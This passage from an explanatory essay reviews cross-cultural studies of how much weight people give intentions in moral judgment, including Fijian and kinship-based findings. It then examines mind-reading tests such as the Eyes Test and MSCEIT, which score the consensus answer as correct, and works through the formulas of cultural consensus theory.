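In his post for Cognition and Culture, Sperber doubted that the study had measured moral judgment. He questioned whether phrases like "bad person", "on purpose" and "punishment" have similar enough meanings across ten languages to make the numbers comparable. Yasawans had given similarly mild ratings to every act in the main set of stories, and Sperber thought they might have decided that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer.

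He also objected that the stories might describe different offenses in different places. The theft is between strangers, but nearly all Yasawans know each other. Earlier research there found that villagers consider it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow villagers. A Yasawan who judges the theft mildly may therefore be thinking about strangers and property, not disregarding the thief's intentions.

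Barrett replied that he accepted many of these criticisms. He wrote that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, and that his team had chosen to collect comparable data in many places rather than understand any one place in depth. Another commenter, Thom Scott-Phillips, asked how the article could then conclude that moral judgments vary, when the data showed only that answers vary. Sperber proposed that anthropologists instead combine fieldwork with experiments designed for each society, and accept that the results might be only roughly comparable.

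Sperber's suggestion about the middle of the scale does not fit all the evidence, because Yasawans did use the scale to distinguish self-defense from an unprovoked blow. McNamara, Willard and colleagues returned to the island with more stories for *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies* (2019), which compared indigenous Fijians from Yasawa, known as iTaukei, with North Americans and with Indo-Fijians, whose culture does not treat minds as opaque. The iTaukei judged accidental harms more harshly than either other group. According to Curtin and colleagues, the iTaukei also judged failed attempts to cause harm as somewhat bad, so they did not disregard intentions entirely.

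Willard told Medical Xpress that Indo-Fijians are a useful comparison because they live under the same government and legal system, so these can't explain the difference. But the two groups differ in other ways besides their beliefs about minds, including religion, so opacity of mind is not the only possible explanation.

McNamara and colleagues also prompted some people to think about thoughts and others to think about actions before they judged the stories. The prompt about thoughts led the iTaukei to give more weight to intentions, and it affected them more than the other groups. Curtin and colleagues infer that intentions are not normally prominent in iTaukei thinking. They argue that a reminder would probably have made no difference if people had already been considering intentions privately and leaving them out of their answers. But someone who thinks it rude to discuss other people's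 thoughts might take the prompt as permission to do so.

A separate experiment by the same researchers gives better evidence of a difference in thinking. Indigenous Fijians were less likely than Indo-Fijians or North Americans to predict that a person would act on a false belief, and they reported thinking less about others' minds. Curtin and colleagues describe this as a weaker tendency to consider mental states, not an inability to do so. The difference still matters for agreement, because an observer who doesn't consider a person's false belief may attribute a different intention to him than an observer who does.

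### Kinship and accidental killing

Outcome-based judgment also occurs outside the Pacific. Curtin and colleagues searched ethnographies of 146 societies for strict liability, rules that hold people responsible for harm whatever they intended. The ethnographies had enough information on only 38 societies, mostly about deaths. Sixteen of these clearly had strict liability, 10 were intermediate and 12 did not have it. Among the Suku of Congo, for example, a killer's side had to hand over two slaves whether he had planned the death or caused it by accident.

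Even trained readers found these cases hard to classify. The two coders at first gave the same rating to 64 percent of societies, but they matched on 95 percent of the 20 societies where both felt confident. They counted the Igbo of Nigeria as intermediate because some Igbo communities imposed the same penalty for accidental and deliberate killing. People in these communities agreed that an accidental killer had not meant to kill. They imposed the same penalty because they took the accident as evidence that he had already committed a hidden abomination against Ala, the earth deity.

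Curtin and colleagues think that kinship explains much of the variation in how people weigh intentions, and they give three possible reasons. The first is that people who often have to choose new friends, spouses and business partners need to know their character. In a society of large, close-knit clans, people have less choice of partners, and knowing someone's relatives and obligations may be enough to predict what they will do.

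The second reason is that judging by outcomes can keep the peace. If a man from clan A kills a man from clan B, the two clans may agree about what happened but not about what he intended. Clan A will be sure it was an accident, clan B will be sure it was murder, and there may be nobody impartial to decide. Observers on opposite sides disagreed in the same way in the studies of protests and police chases. A rule that ignores intention and fixes a payment lets the clans settle the matter anyway. On this account, some societies adopted strict liability because people disagreed about intentions, so it may be a sign that people care too much about intentions to agree on them.

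The third reason is that close kinship makes people distinguish more sharply between insiders and outsiders, and outsiders' minds may seem harder to read or less worth trying to read. The team could not test the three reasons separately.

Researchers could test whether kinship predicts how people answered in the 2016 study. For each society, an ethnographer who knew it described its marriage customs, households, clans and land ownership, and three coders who did not know the results turned the descriptions into a score from 0 to 1.

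| Society | Country | People | Kinship score | Overall effect of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | United States | 39 | 0.01 | Among the two largest |
| Storozhnitsa | Ukraine | 28 | 0.09 | Among the two largest |
| Shuar | Ecuador | 35 | 0.20 | In between |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | 32 | 0.22 | In between |
| Hadza | Tanzania | 29 | 0.25 | In between |
| Karo Batak | Indonesia | 31 | 0.40 | In between |
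| Martu | Australia | 18 | 0.41 | In between |
| Himba | Namibia | 24 | 0.55 | Not significant |
| Sursurunga | Papua New Guinea | 20 | 0.66 | In between |
| Yasawa | Fiji | 66 | 0.85 | Not significant |

Intent affected judgments less in societies with more intensive kinship. In a society with average kinship intensity, high intent made judgments harsher by 0.66 standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of kinship intensity reduced this effect by 0.30 (interval 0.22 to 0.39). The pattern was strongest for theft and also clear for striking and poisoning, but not for food taboos. It remained when the researchers left out Los Angeles, the only city, and when they accounted for the risk of droughts, floods and earthquakes.

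The narrow interval makes this result look more certain than it is. Kinship varies only between societies, so the comparison rests on ten societies, however many people live in them. The team's model allowed each society to be harsher or milder in general, but it did not allow the importance of intent to differ between societies for reasons other than kinship. Some societies evidently do differ in this way. The Sursurunga have more intensive kinship than the Himba, but intent affected the Sursurunga's judgments and had no significant overall effect on the Himba's. The Hadza's kinship score is close to those of the Shuar and Tsimane, yet Barrett and colleagues list the Hadza among the societies where intentions played little or no part in judgments of theft and poisoning.

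The ethnographies provided a partly independent test, but the result was inconclusive. The estimated odds of a more outcome-based rule rose by 40 percent with each standard deviation of kinship, but the interval ran from a decrease of about 30 percent to a threefold increase.

Japan provides some indirect support for the kinship account. Japanese participants in a 1992 study gave less weight to intentions than Americans did, even though Japan had borrowed many of its legal institutions from the West. Curtin and colleagues argue that these borrowed institutions make it harder to attribute the difference to a lack of impartial courts, and note that kinship has long been important in organizing Japanese society.

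### The society or the situation

Five years after the ten-society study, Barrett and Saxe argued against ranking cultures by how much weight they give to mental states. They accept that cultures differ, but think the differences depend heavily on who is judging what, and why. People in every society studied so far take mental states into account in some situations and ignore them in others.

In the 2016 data, the importance of intent varied about as much from one kind of wrong to another as from one society to another (variances of 0.25 and 0.26). The variance for particular combinations of society and wrong was larger, at 0.64, but it describes how harshly each society judges theft or poisoning in general, whatever the person intended. An additional model in the original article is more relevant because it measures how the effect of intent itself varied between combinations, which added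 a further variance of 0.23. The society, the kind of wrong and the combination of the two therefore seem to matter about equally. That is a good reason not to rank cultures on a single scale, but it doesn't mean the differences between them are small.

Americans also tend to ignore intentions in some situations, such as when they judge whether a driver broke a speed limit. In one experiment, American students held a truck driver who hit a cyclist more liable if he was driving for a business. American courts can order compensation without finding that the person responsible meant harm, and they reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct. The Enga of Papua New Guinea make a similar distinction. Their village courts arrange payments that restore good relations after accidents and first offenses, and they send serious or repeat offenders to the formal courts, which require evidence of intent.

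Some cultures that seem to differ in how much weight they give intentions may instead differ in the mental states they attribute to people. In one story, a man puts insecticide in the local water because he believes it is harmless. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think nobody should put anything in it. They would agree with people in Los Angeles that the man didn't mean to poison anyone, but they might think he was reckless, while people in Los Angeles think he was unlucky. A researcher who asked only whether he acted on purpose would miss this disagreement about his state of mind.

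Food taboos may be less of a special case than the 2016 figures suggest. In early experiments, people gave less weight to intent when an act was disgusting than when it was harmful. Kupfer and colleagues report that this difference disappears in newer studies that give people the same information about intent in both cases, even in Iran, where purity is an important part of morality. Curtin and colleagues also found that people in societies with weak kinship judged food violations leniently. If hardly anyone considers eating the wrong food a serious offense, there is little blame for an innocent intention to reduce.

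In their 2026 review, Kupfer and colleagues combine these findings into one account. They think people everywhere can reason about minds but do so mainly when the benefit justifies the effort. This reasoning is more useful when people can choose whom to deal with, and less useful when relationships are fixed, danger is high, or arguing about motives could start a feud. The same society can reason about motives in some situations and not in others. Before punishing a man who deserted a raid, Turkana cattle raiders openly discuss whether he did so out of cowardice.

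This account fits most of the evidence, but it could also explain almost any result after the fact. If people in a dangerous place disregard intentions, researchers can say they need deterrence, and if they discuss intentions carefully, researchers can say they need to know whom they can rely on. To test the account, researchers would have to measure how much reading minds helps and harms people in several places before predicting how people there will judge.

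### Agreement about the intention itself

Most of these studies measured blame rather than attributions. Barrett's team asked whether the man in each story acted on purpose or by accident, but mainly to check how people had understood the story. The team based its conclusions on the questions about badness, punishment and reputation, and put the answers about purpose in a supplement. The moral judgments clustered together, separately from the answers about what had happened in the story, so differences in blame are a poor guide to differences in attribution.

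Even high agreement on that question would be weak evidence in half of the stories. When a narrator says that a man tripped, listeners only need to understand the sentence to call it an accident, much as readers only needed to understand the story when it stated what John was thinking. The versions that gave only a motive are more informative, because listeners had to decide for themselves whether a man who had seen expensive things in a bag took the bag deliberately.

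The order of the questions could also affect the answers. *God's mind on morality* describes research in Fiji and North America that used questions adapted from Barrett's study. Participants always rated how good or bad an act was before saying whether it was on purpose. Given the side-effect effect, someone who had just called an act very bad might be more likely to call it deliberate.

Studies of the side-effect effect, the tendency to call bad side effects intentional more often than good ones, measure attributions directly. Knobe and Burra found the effect among Hindi speakers, which suggested that it was not due only to the English word "intentionally". Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) then tested 11 groups of adults in eight very different cultures. The effect did not appear everywhere, and in Samoa and Vanuatu it was reversed.

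Observers may therefore agree more with their neighbors than with people elsewhere, much as those who judged the protest agreed more with people who shared their outlook. Researchers who studied only one place would not see the disagreement between places.

A rating scale can also hide what people in societies with opacity of mind think. The scale in the Fijian research runs from "intentional" to "accidental". A person who chooses the middle may mean that the act was partly deliberate, or that nobody can know. If two people choose it for these different reasons, the data will show perfect agreement. Researchers could separate these meanings by offering "nobody can know" as a separate answer and reporting both how often people chose it and how often the rest agreed.

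## Tests that count the most common answer as correct

A test of how well people read minds needs a correct answer to every question. Barrett's players in Berlin had instructions to chase, court or fight, so observers' answers could be checked against those instructions. Photographs of faces seldom come with a record of what the person felt, and the makers of several well-known tests have instead counted the most common answer as correct. In *Theoretical limitations on mindreading measures*, Conway, Long and colleagues ask how anyone can measure mindreading accurately without an independent truth to check the "correct" answer against.

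### Four words for a pair of eyes

The best-known test of this kind is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test. Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues at Cambridge published the current version in 2001. It has 36 black-and-white photographs, each showing the area around a person's eyes. For each one, the test-taker picks which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling, such as "terrified", "upset", "arrogant" or "annoyed". The score is the number of answers that match the key. *The 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test' may be less robust* (Young, 2025) reports that researchers have used the test in more than 1,500 studies and translated it into at least 39 languages.

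Baron-Cohen's team took the photographs from magazines and chose a target word and three wrong words for each. According to *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, an article in The Transmitter by critics of the test, the team then showed each question to eight judges and kept it if at least five chose the target and no more than two chose the same wrong word. Otherwise, the team changed the words and tried again with new judges, until 40 questions had passed. The team never asked the judges whether the target was a good description or what word they would have used themselves.

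The team then gave the 40 questions to 225 people in Britain, 103 of them Cambridge students. A question passed if at least 50 percent of people chose the target and no more than 25 percent chose the same foil. Thirty-six passed. The team called these cut-offs "arbitrarily selected", as Higgins, Ross and colleagues (2022) note in *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test shows poor psychometric properties*.

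The cut-offs allow a good deal of disagreement. A question passes if half of people choose the target answer and the rest divide evenly among the other options, although two random people would then give the same answer only a third of the time. Some of the measured agreement also results from the procedure itself, because Baron-Cohen's team revised the questions until judges agreed. Some developers similarly keep only the annotators who agree with them.

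### Taking away the word list

In *Words are a context for mental inference*, Betz, Hoemann and Barrett (2019) had some people take the Eyes Test as usual, choosing from a list of words, and others describe the photographs in their own words. With the list, people usually choose the target word about 70 percent of the time. Without it, according to The Transmitter, fewer than 10 percent of answers were similar in meaning to the target, and only 40 percent were of the same broad kind (positive, negative or neutral). If the three kinds were equally common, random answers would match the target's kind a third of the time.

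Some drop was inevitable, because a person may recognize an expression without finding the word for it. Lim, Brewer and colleagues (2023), in *Response format changes the reading the mind in the eyes test performance*, accepted synonyms, such as "suspicious" and "leery" for "skeptical", but not "confused". They gave a ten-question version to 141 adults, about half of them autistic. Non-autistic adults averaged 8.5 correct answers with the list and 2.8 without it, and autistic adults averaged 6.0 and 1.5.

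Lucky guesses can't explain such a large difference. If non-autistic adults had known 2.8 answers and guessed the rest from four options, they would have averaged about 4.6. The list may have reminded them of the right word or let them rule out the wrong ones. The Transmitter gives an example of a photograph for which elimination seems likely. In a 2011 study, people who saw it without any words rated the expression as positive on average, but its four options, "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified", are all negative. Many people choose the target, "distrustful", perhaps because it seems the least bad.

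If so, people can agree on an answer that few of them believe. The Eyes Test counts a poor description as correct if people agree on it, whereas Barrett's observers, who also chose from a list, were still counted as wrong when they agreed on a wrong label.

*Words matter when inferring emotions* (2023), a German study, had 64 people describe each picture freely and then choose from a list. The researchers scored answers by what the picture was meant to show, and accepted that these answers "could not be objectively judged as right or wrong". The list again helped when people saw only the eyes. It helped less with short films of whole faces showing basic emotions such as anger and happiness, so people may need less prompting when they see more of the face and the emotion is familiar. For a few cartoon faces, including one meant to show excitement, people matched the intended emotion more often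 without the list.

In *A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (Hafner, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), 640 American students took the test and rated how well each of the four words described each photograph. For a quarter of the photographs, they rated one of the words counted as wrong about as highly as the one counted as correct, so a test-taker can lose a point for choosing a word that other people think fits about as well. People who knew the words better scored higher.

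### What the scores measure

Higgins and colleagues gave the test to 1,181 adults chosen to resemble the population of the United States, who on average matched the key on 65 percent of questions. Eight of the 36 questions would have failed the original cut-offs. On each of these, more than a quarter of people chose the same wrong answer, and on two, fewer than half chose the answer in the key.

If the test measures a single ability, people who do well on one question should tend to do well on others. The total scores had an internal consistency of 0.75, measured with Cronbach's alpha (a different statistic from Krippendorff's), which is usually considered acceptable but partly reflects the length of the test. By the Spearman-Brown formula, applied here to questions instead of observers, 36 questions would reach 0.75 even if any two of them correlated at only about 0.08. Higgins and colleagues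 also looked for groups of questions that might measure separate abilities, but no grouping fitted the data well. Even the two questions with the target "cautious" had a correlation of only 0.10.

The same research group later analyzed nine existing data sets of 558 to 9,267 people. Young reports that more than three quarters of people chose the target for eight of the questions in every data set. In four data sets, fewer than half of people chose the target for at least one question. Where the researchers could check for popular foils, two to four questions failed. People therefore agree well about some pairs of eyes, and the number of doubtful questions depends on who takes the test.

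In 2024 Higgins and three colleagues published a review of 1,461 studies that used the test. The Transmitter reports that 63 percent of the studies gave none of six main kinds of evidence that the scores were valid, and that the rest often found poor validity. The reviewers recommended that researchers stop using the test.

Murphy and Hall (2024), in *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray*, replied that this was unwarranted. They argued that the review confused poor reporting by the test's users with poor validity of the test, and gave too little weight to how scores relate to other measures. They are right that the 63 percent mainly reflects researchers' habits. The reviewers answered in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (2024) that their conclusion rested on several kinds of evidence, and repeated their recommendation.

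Some external evidence does favor the Eyes Test, which evidently measures something that matters in other tasks. In the study by Lim and colleagues, scores with the word list correlated 0.59 with scores on a test in which people interpret films of sarcasm, white lies and other social situations. Autistic adults scored lower than non-autistic adults both with and without the list, so the list alone does not produce that difference.

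But a score can be useful even if the answer key isn't true. Someone who knows how most people interpret a certain look may do well in conversation and on other tests, whether or not the people in the magazine photographs felt what the key implies. In *Predictors of performance on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, Eddy and Hansen (2020) gave 180 students both the Eyes Test and a similar test with photographs of cats' eyes. Scores on the two were strongly correlated, even after the researchers accounted for how well the students judged people's ages from their eyes. The skill the students used on people's eyes also helped them with cats' eyes, even though cats can't confirm what they felt.

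### Scoring emotional intelligence by popularity

The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) gives each answer partial credit in proportion to its popularity. The psychologists John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso designed it to measure emotional intelligence as an ability, instead of asking people how good they think they are with emotions. People taking it answer 141 questions, such as how much sadness a face expresses or how well a certain action would help someone stay in a good mood.

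Under general consensus scoring, the score for an answer is the proportion of a large sample who gave the same answer. Suppose 60 percent of the sample rate a woman's sadness as 3 out of 5, 20 percent rate it as 4, and the rest choose other numbers. A test-taker who answers 3 scores 0.60, and one who answers 4 scores 0.20. If the woman was hiding a lot of grief and 4 is the better answer, the more perceptive test-taker scores a third as much as one who agrees with the majority.

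Critics such as Gerald Matthews, Moshe Zeidner and Richard Roberts object that consensus scoring can't identify people who are unusually perceptive. An ordinary intelligence test separates very able people from fairly able ones by including questions that most people get wrong. But when most people give the same wrong answer, consensus scoring counts it as correct. Someone who gives the most popular answer every time gets the highest possible score, so the test can identify people who understand less than the majority but not those who understand more.

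Scoring people against experts' answers might solve this problem if experts notice what the public misses. In 2003 Mayer and his colleagues compared the answers of 21 emotion researchers with those of about 2,100 members of the public. The share of experts who chose each answer correlated about 0.9 with the share of the public who chose it. People therefore get nearly the same score whether they are scored against the experts' answers or the public's. The experts also agreed with each other more than members of the public did, especially about faces.

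Mayer's team took this as support for consensus scoring. They argue that emotional signals work only because people share an understanding of them, so what most people see in a face is good evidence of what it expresses. But the close match also means that the expert key hardly addresses the objection. If the experts saw much that the public missed, the two keys should differ more. Perhaps special insight would help on few of the test's questions, or perhaps the experts learned the same conventions as everyone else. The expert key is also a count of votes, so an unusually perceptive expert would lose points too. A correlation across all possible answers can also be high because both groups avoid the same obviously bad ones, even if they disagree about which plausible answer is best.

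A test-maker can take the correct answers from a theory instead of using the most common ones. For the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (2008), Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts used a theory of which emotion follows from which kind of event. Someone who correctly disagrees with the majority can then score well, but only if the theory is right.

### Working out the answers without a key

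Anthropologists have a more formal argument for trusting agreement. When they ask people in an unfamiliar community which illnesses are contagious, they don't know the accepted answers or which people are well informed. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder showed that researchers can work out both from how often people give the same answers, using a method called cultural consensus theory.

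In this model, each question has one correct answer out of L options. Informant i knows it with probability D_i, which Romney and his co-authors call the informant's competence, and otherwise guesses at random. Two informants i and j can match in two ways. Both may know the answer, with probability D_iD_j. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, and the guess matches the other's answer with probability 1/L. The chance of a match is therefore

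M_ij = D_iD_j + (1 − D_iD_j)/L.

If both have a competence of 0.7 and there are four options, they match 0.49 + 0.51/4, or about 62 percent, of the time.

The researcher observes the match rate and can rearrange the formula to get the product of the two competences:

D_iD_j = (L × M_ij − 1)/(L − 1).

This is chance-corrected agreement, with 1/L as the chance rate. One pair isn't enough to separate the two competences, but three people are. Suppose Ines, Jonas and Karim answer many four-option questions:

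| Pair | Share of matching answers | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Ines and Jonas | 72.25% | 0.63 |
| Ines and Karim | 45.25% | 0.27 |
| Jonas and Karim | 40.75% | 0.21 |

Multiplying the two products that include Ines and dividing by the third cancels Jonas's and Karim's competences and leaves the square of hers. This is 0.63 × 0.27 / 0.21 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.7 for Jonas and 0.3 for Karim. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so Ines is rated the best informed only because she matches the other two more than they match each other.

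The researcher then uses the competences to weigh each person's answers. By Bayes' rule, an answer from an informant with competence D multiplies the odds of that option against any other by (1 + (L − 1)D)/(1 − D). This factor is 37 for Ines, 10.3 for Jonas and 2.7 for Karim. If Ines says "wary" and the other two say "bored", the combined factor for "bored" is 10.3 × 2.7, or about 28, which is less than Ines's 37. If all four options were equally likely beforehand, "wary" now has a probability of 55 percent and "bored" 42 percent, although a majority vote would have chosen "bored".

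Agreement among a few competent informants can make an answer almost certain. Under the model, if three people with a competence of 0.7 independently give the same answer, the probability that it is correct is 99.7 percent. Romney and his co-authors checked the method on general-knowledge questions with known answers, and people's estimated competence closely tracked their real scores.

### Testing for a single key

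These calculations work only if everyone shares the same answer key. If they do, a single set of competences should account for the whole table of corrected matches, apart from random variation. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which separates the table into patterns and gives each an eigenvalue, a measure of how much of the agreement it explains. By the usual rule, the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, and no one's estimated competence should be negative. In an example from Guatemala, Romney and his co-authors found that women shared a view of which diseases are contagious but agreed much less about which need hot or cold remedies.

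The rule detects a second answer key only if it differs enough from the first. Suppose a large sample divides equally into two groups, each with its own answer key to the same four-option questions and a competence of 0.7 on that key. If the two keys coincide on 40 percent of questions, the first eigenvalue is only 1.5 times the second, and the researcher correctly rejects a single key. If they coincide on 70 percent, the first eigenvalue is four times the second, so the data pass even though the keys differ on the other 30 percent. A careful researcher could still find the groups by examining the pattern associated with the second eigenvalue, but the rule alone gives no reason to do so.

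It is doubtful that the most common answers on the Eyes Test are correct in every culture where researchers use it. Nearly all the faces are White, and people from non-Western cultures score differently, as Van Staden and Callaghan (2021) note in *An evaluation of the reading the mind in the eyes test's psychometric properties*. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) report in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* that correlations between answers to different questions can also vary between ethnic and language groups within one country. A group with a low average may be worse at reading eyes, or its members may agree with each other on different answers. Researchers can't tell which from the total score, because it counts every departure from the key as a mistake.

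### A mistake that everyone makes

The model also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, one person's wrong answer doesn't make anyone else's more likely. This assumption fails when the same feature of a photograph misleads everyone. For simplicity, the model also treats all questions as equally hard.

Suppose 100 photographs of eyes come with a reliable record of what each person felt. In 30 of them, the person is squinting in bright sunlight, and observers tend to mistake the squint for suspicion. In the other 70, the usual interpretation is right. Each observer reaches the usual interpretation with probability 0.7 and otherwise guesses among four words. Noor, a photographer who recognizes a squint, identifies the real feeling with probability 0.9 and otherwise guesses.

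| | Ordinary observer | Noor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the real feeling | 56.5% | 92.5% |
| Answers that match another ordinary observer's | 62% | 53% |
| Competence estimated from matches | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The ordinary observers match each other exactly as often as informants who know the truth with probability 0.7. If Noor is the only exception, one set of competences fits the table of corrected matches perfectly, so the data pass the test for a single key. But the key is wrong for all 30 squints. Adding more ordinary observers makes the researcher more confident in the key but corrects none of its errors. When three of them agree, the model still gives their answer a 99.7 percent chance of being correct, when the actual chance is about 70 percent.

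Noor is right far more often than anyone else, but the method ranks her as the least competent. She would lose credit under consensus scoring for the same reason. Recruiting more people like her might not reveal the problem either, because even if they made up half of a large sample, the first eigenvalue would be more than four times the second.

Romney and his colleagues usually wanted to know what a community believes, so a mistake the community shares belongs in their answer key. If everyone in a village thinks a harmless rash is contagious, "contagious" is the right answer to a question about the village's beliefs. A doctor would have to examine the rash to find out whether it is contagious. Similarly, the answers about the squints accurately record how people interpret those photographs, but only the people in them could say whether they felt suspicious.
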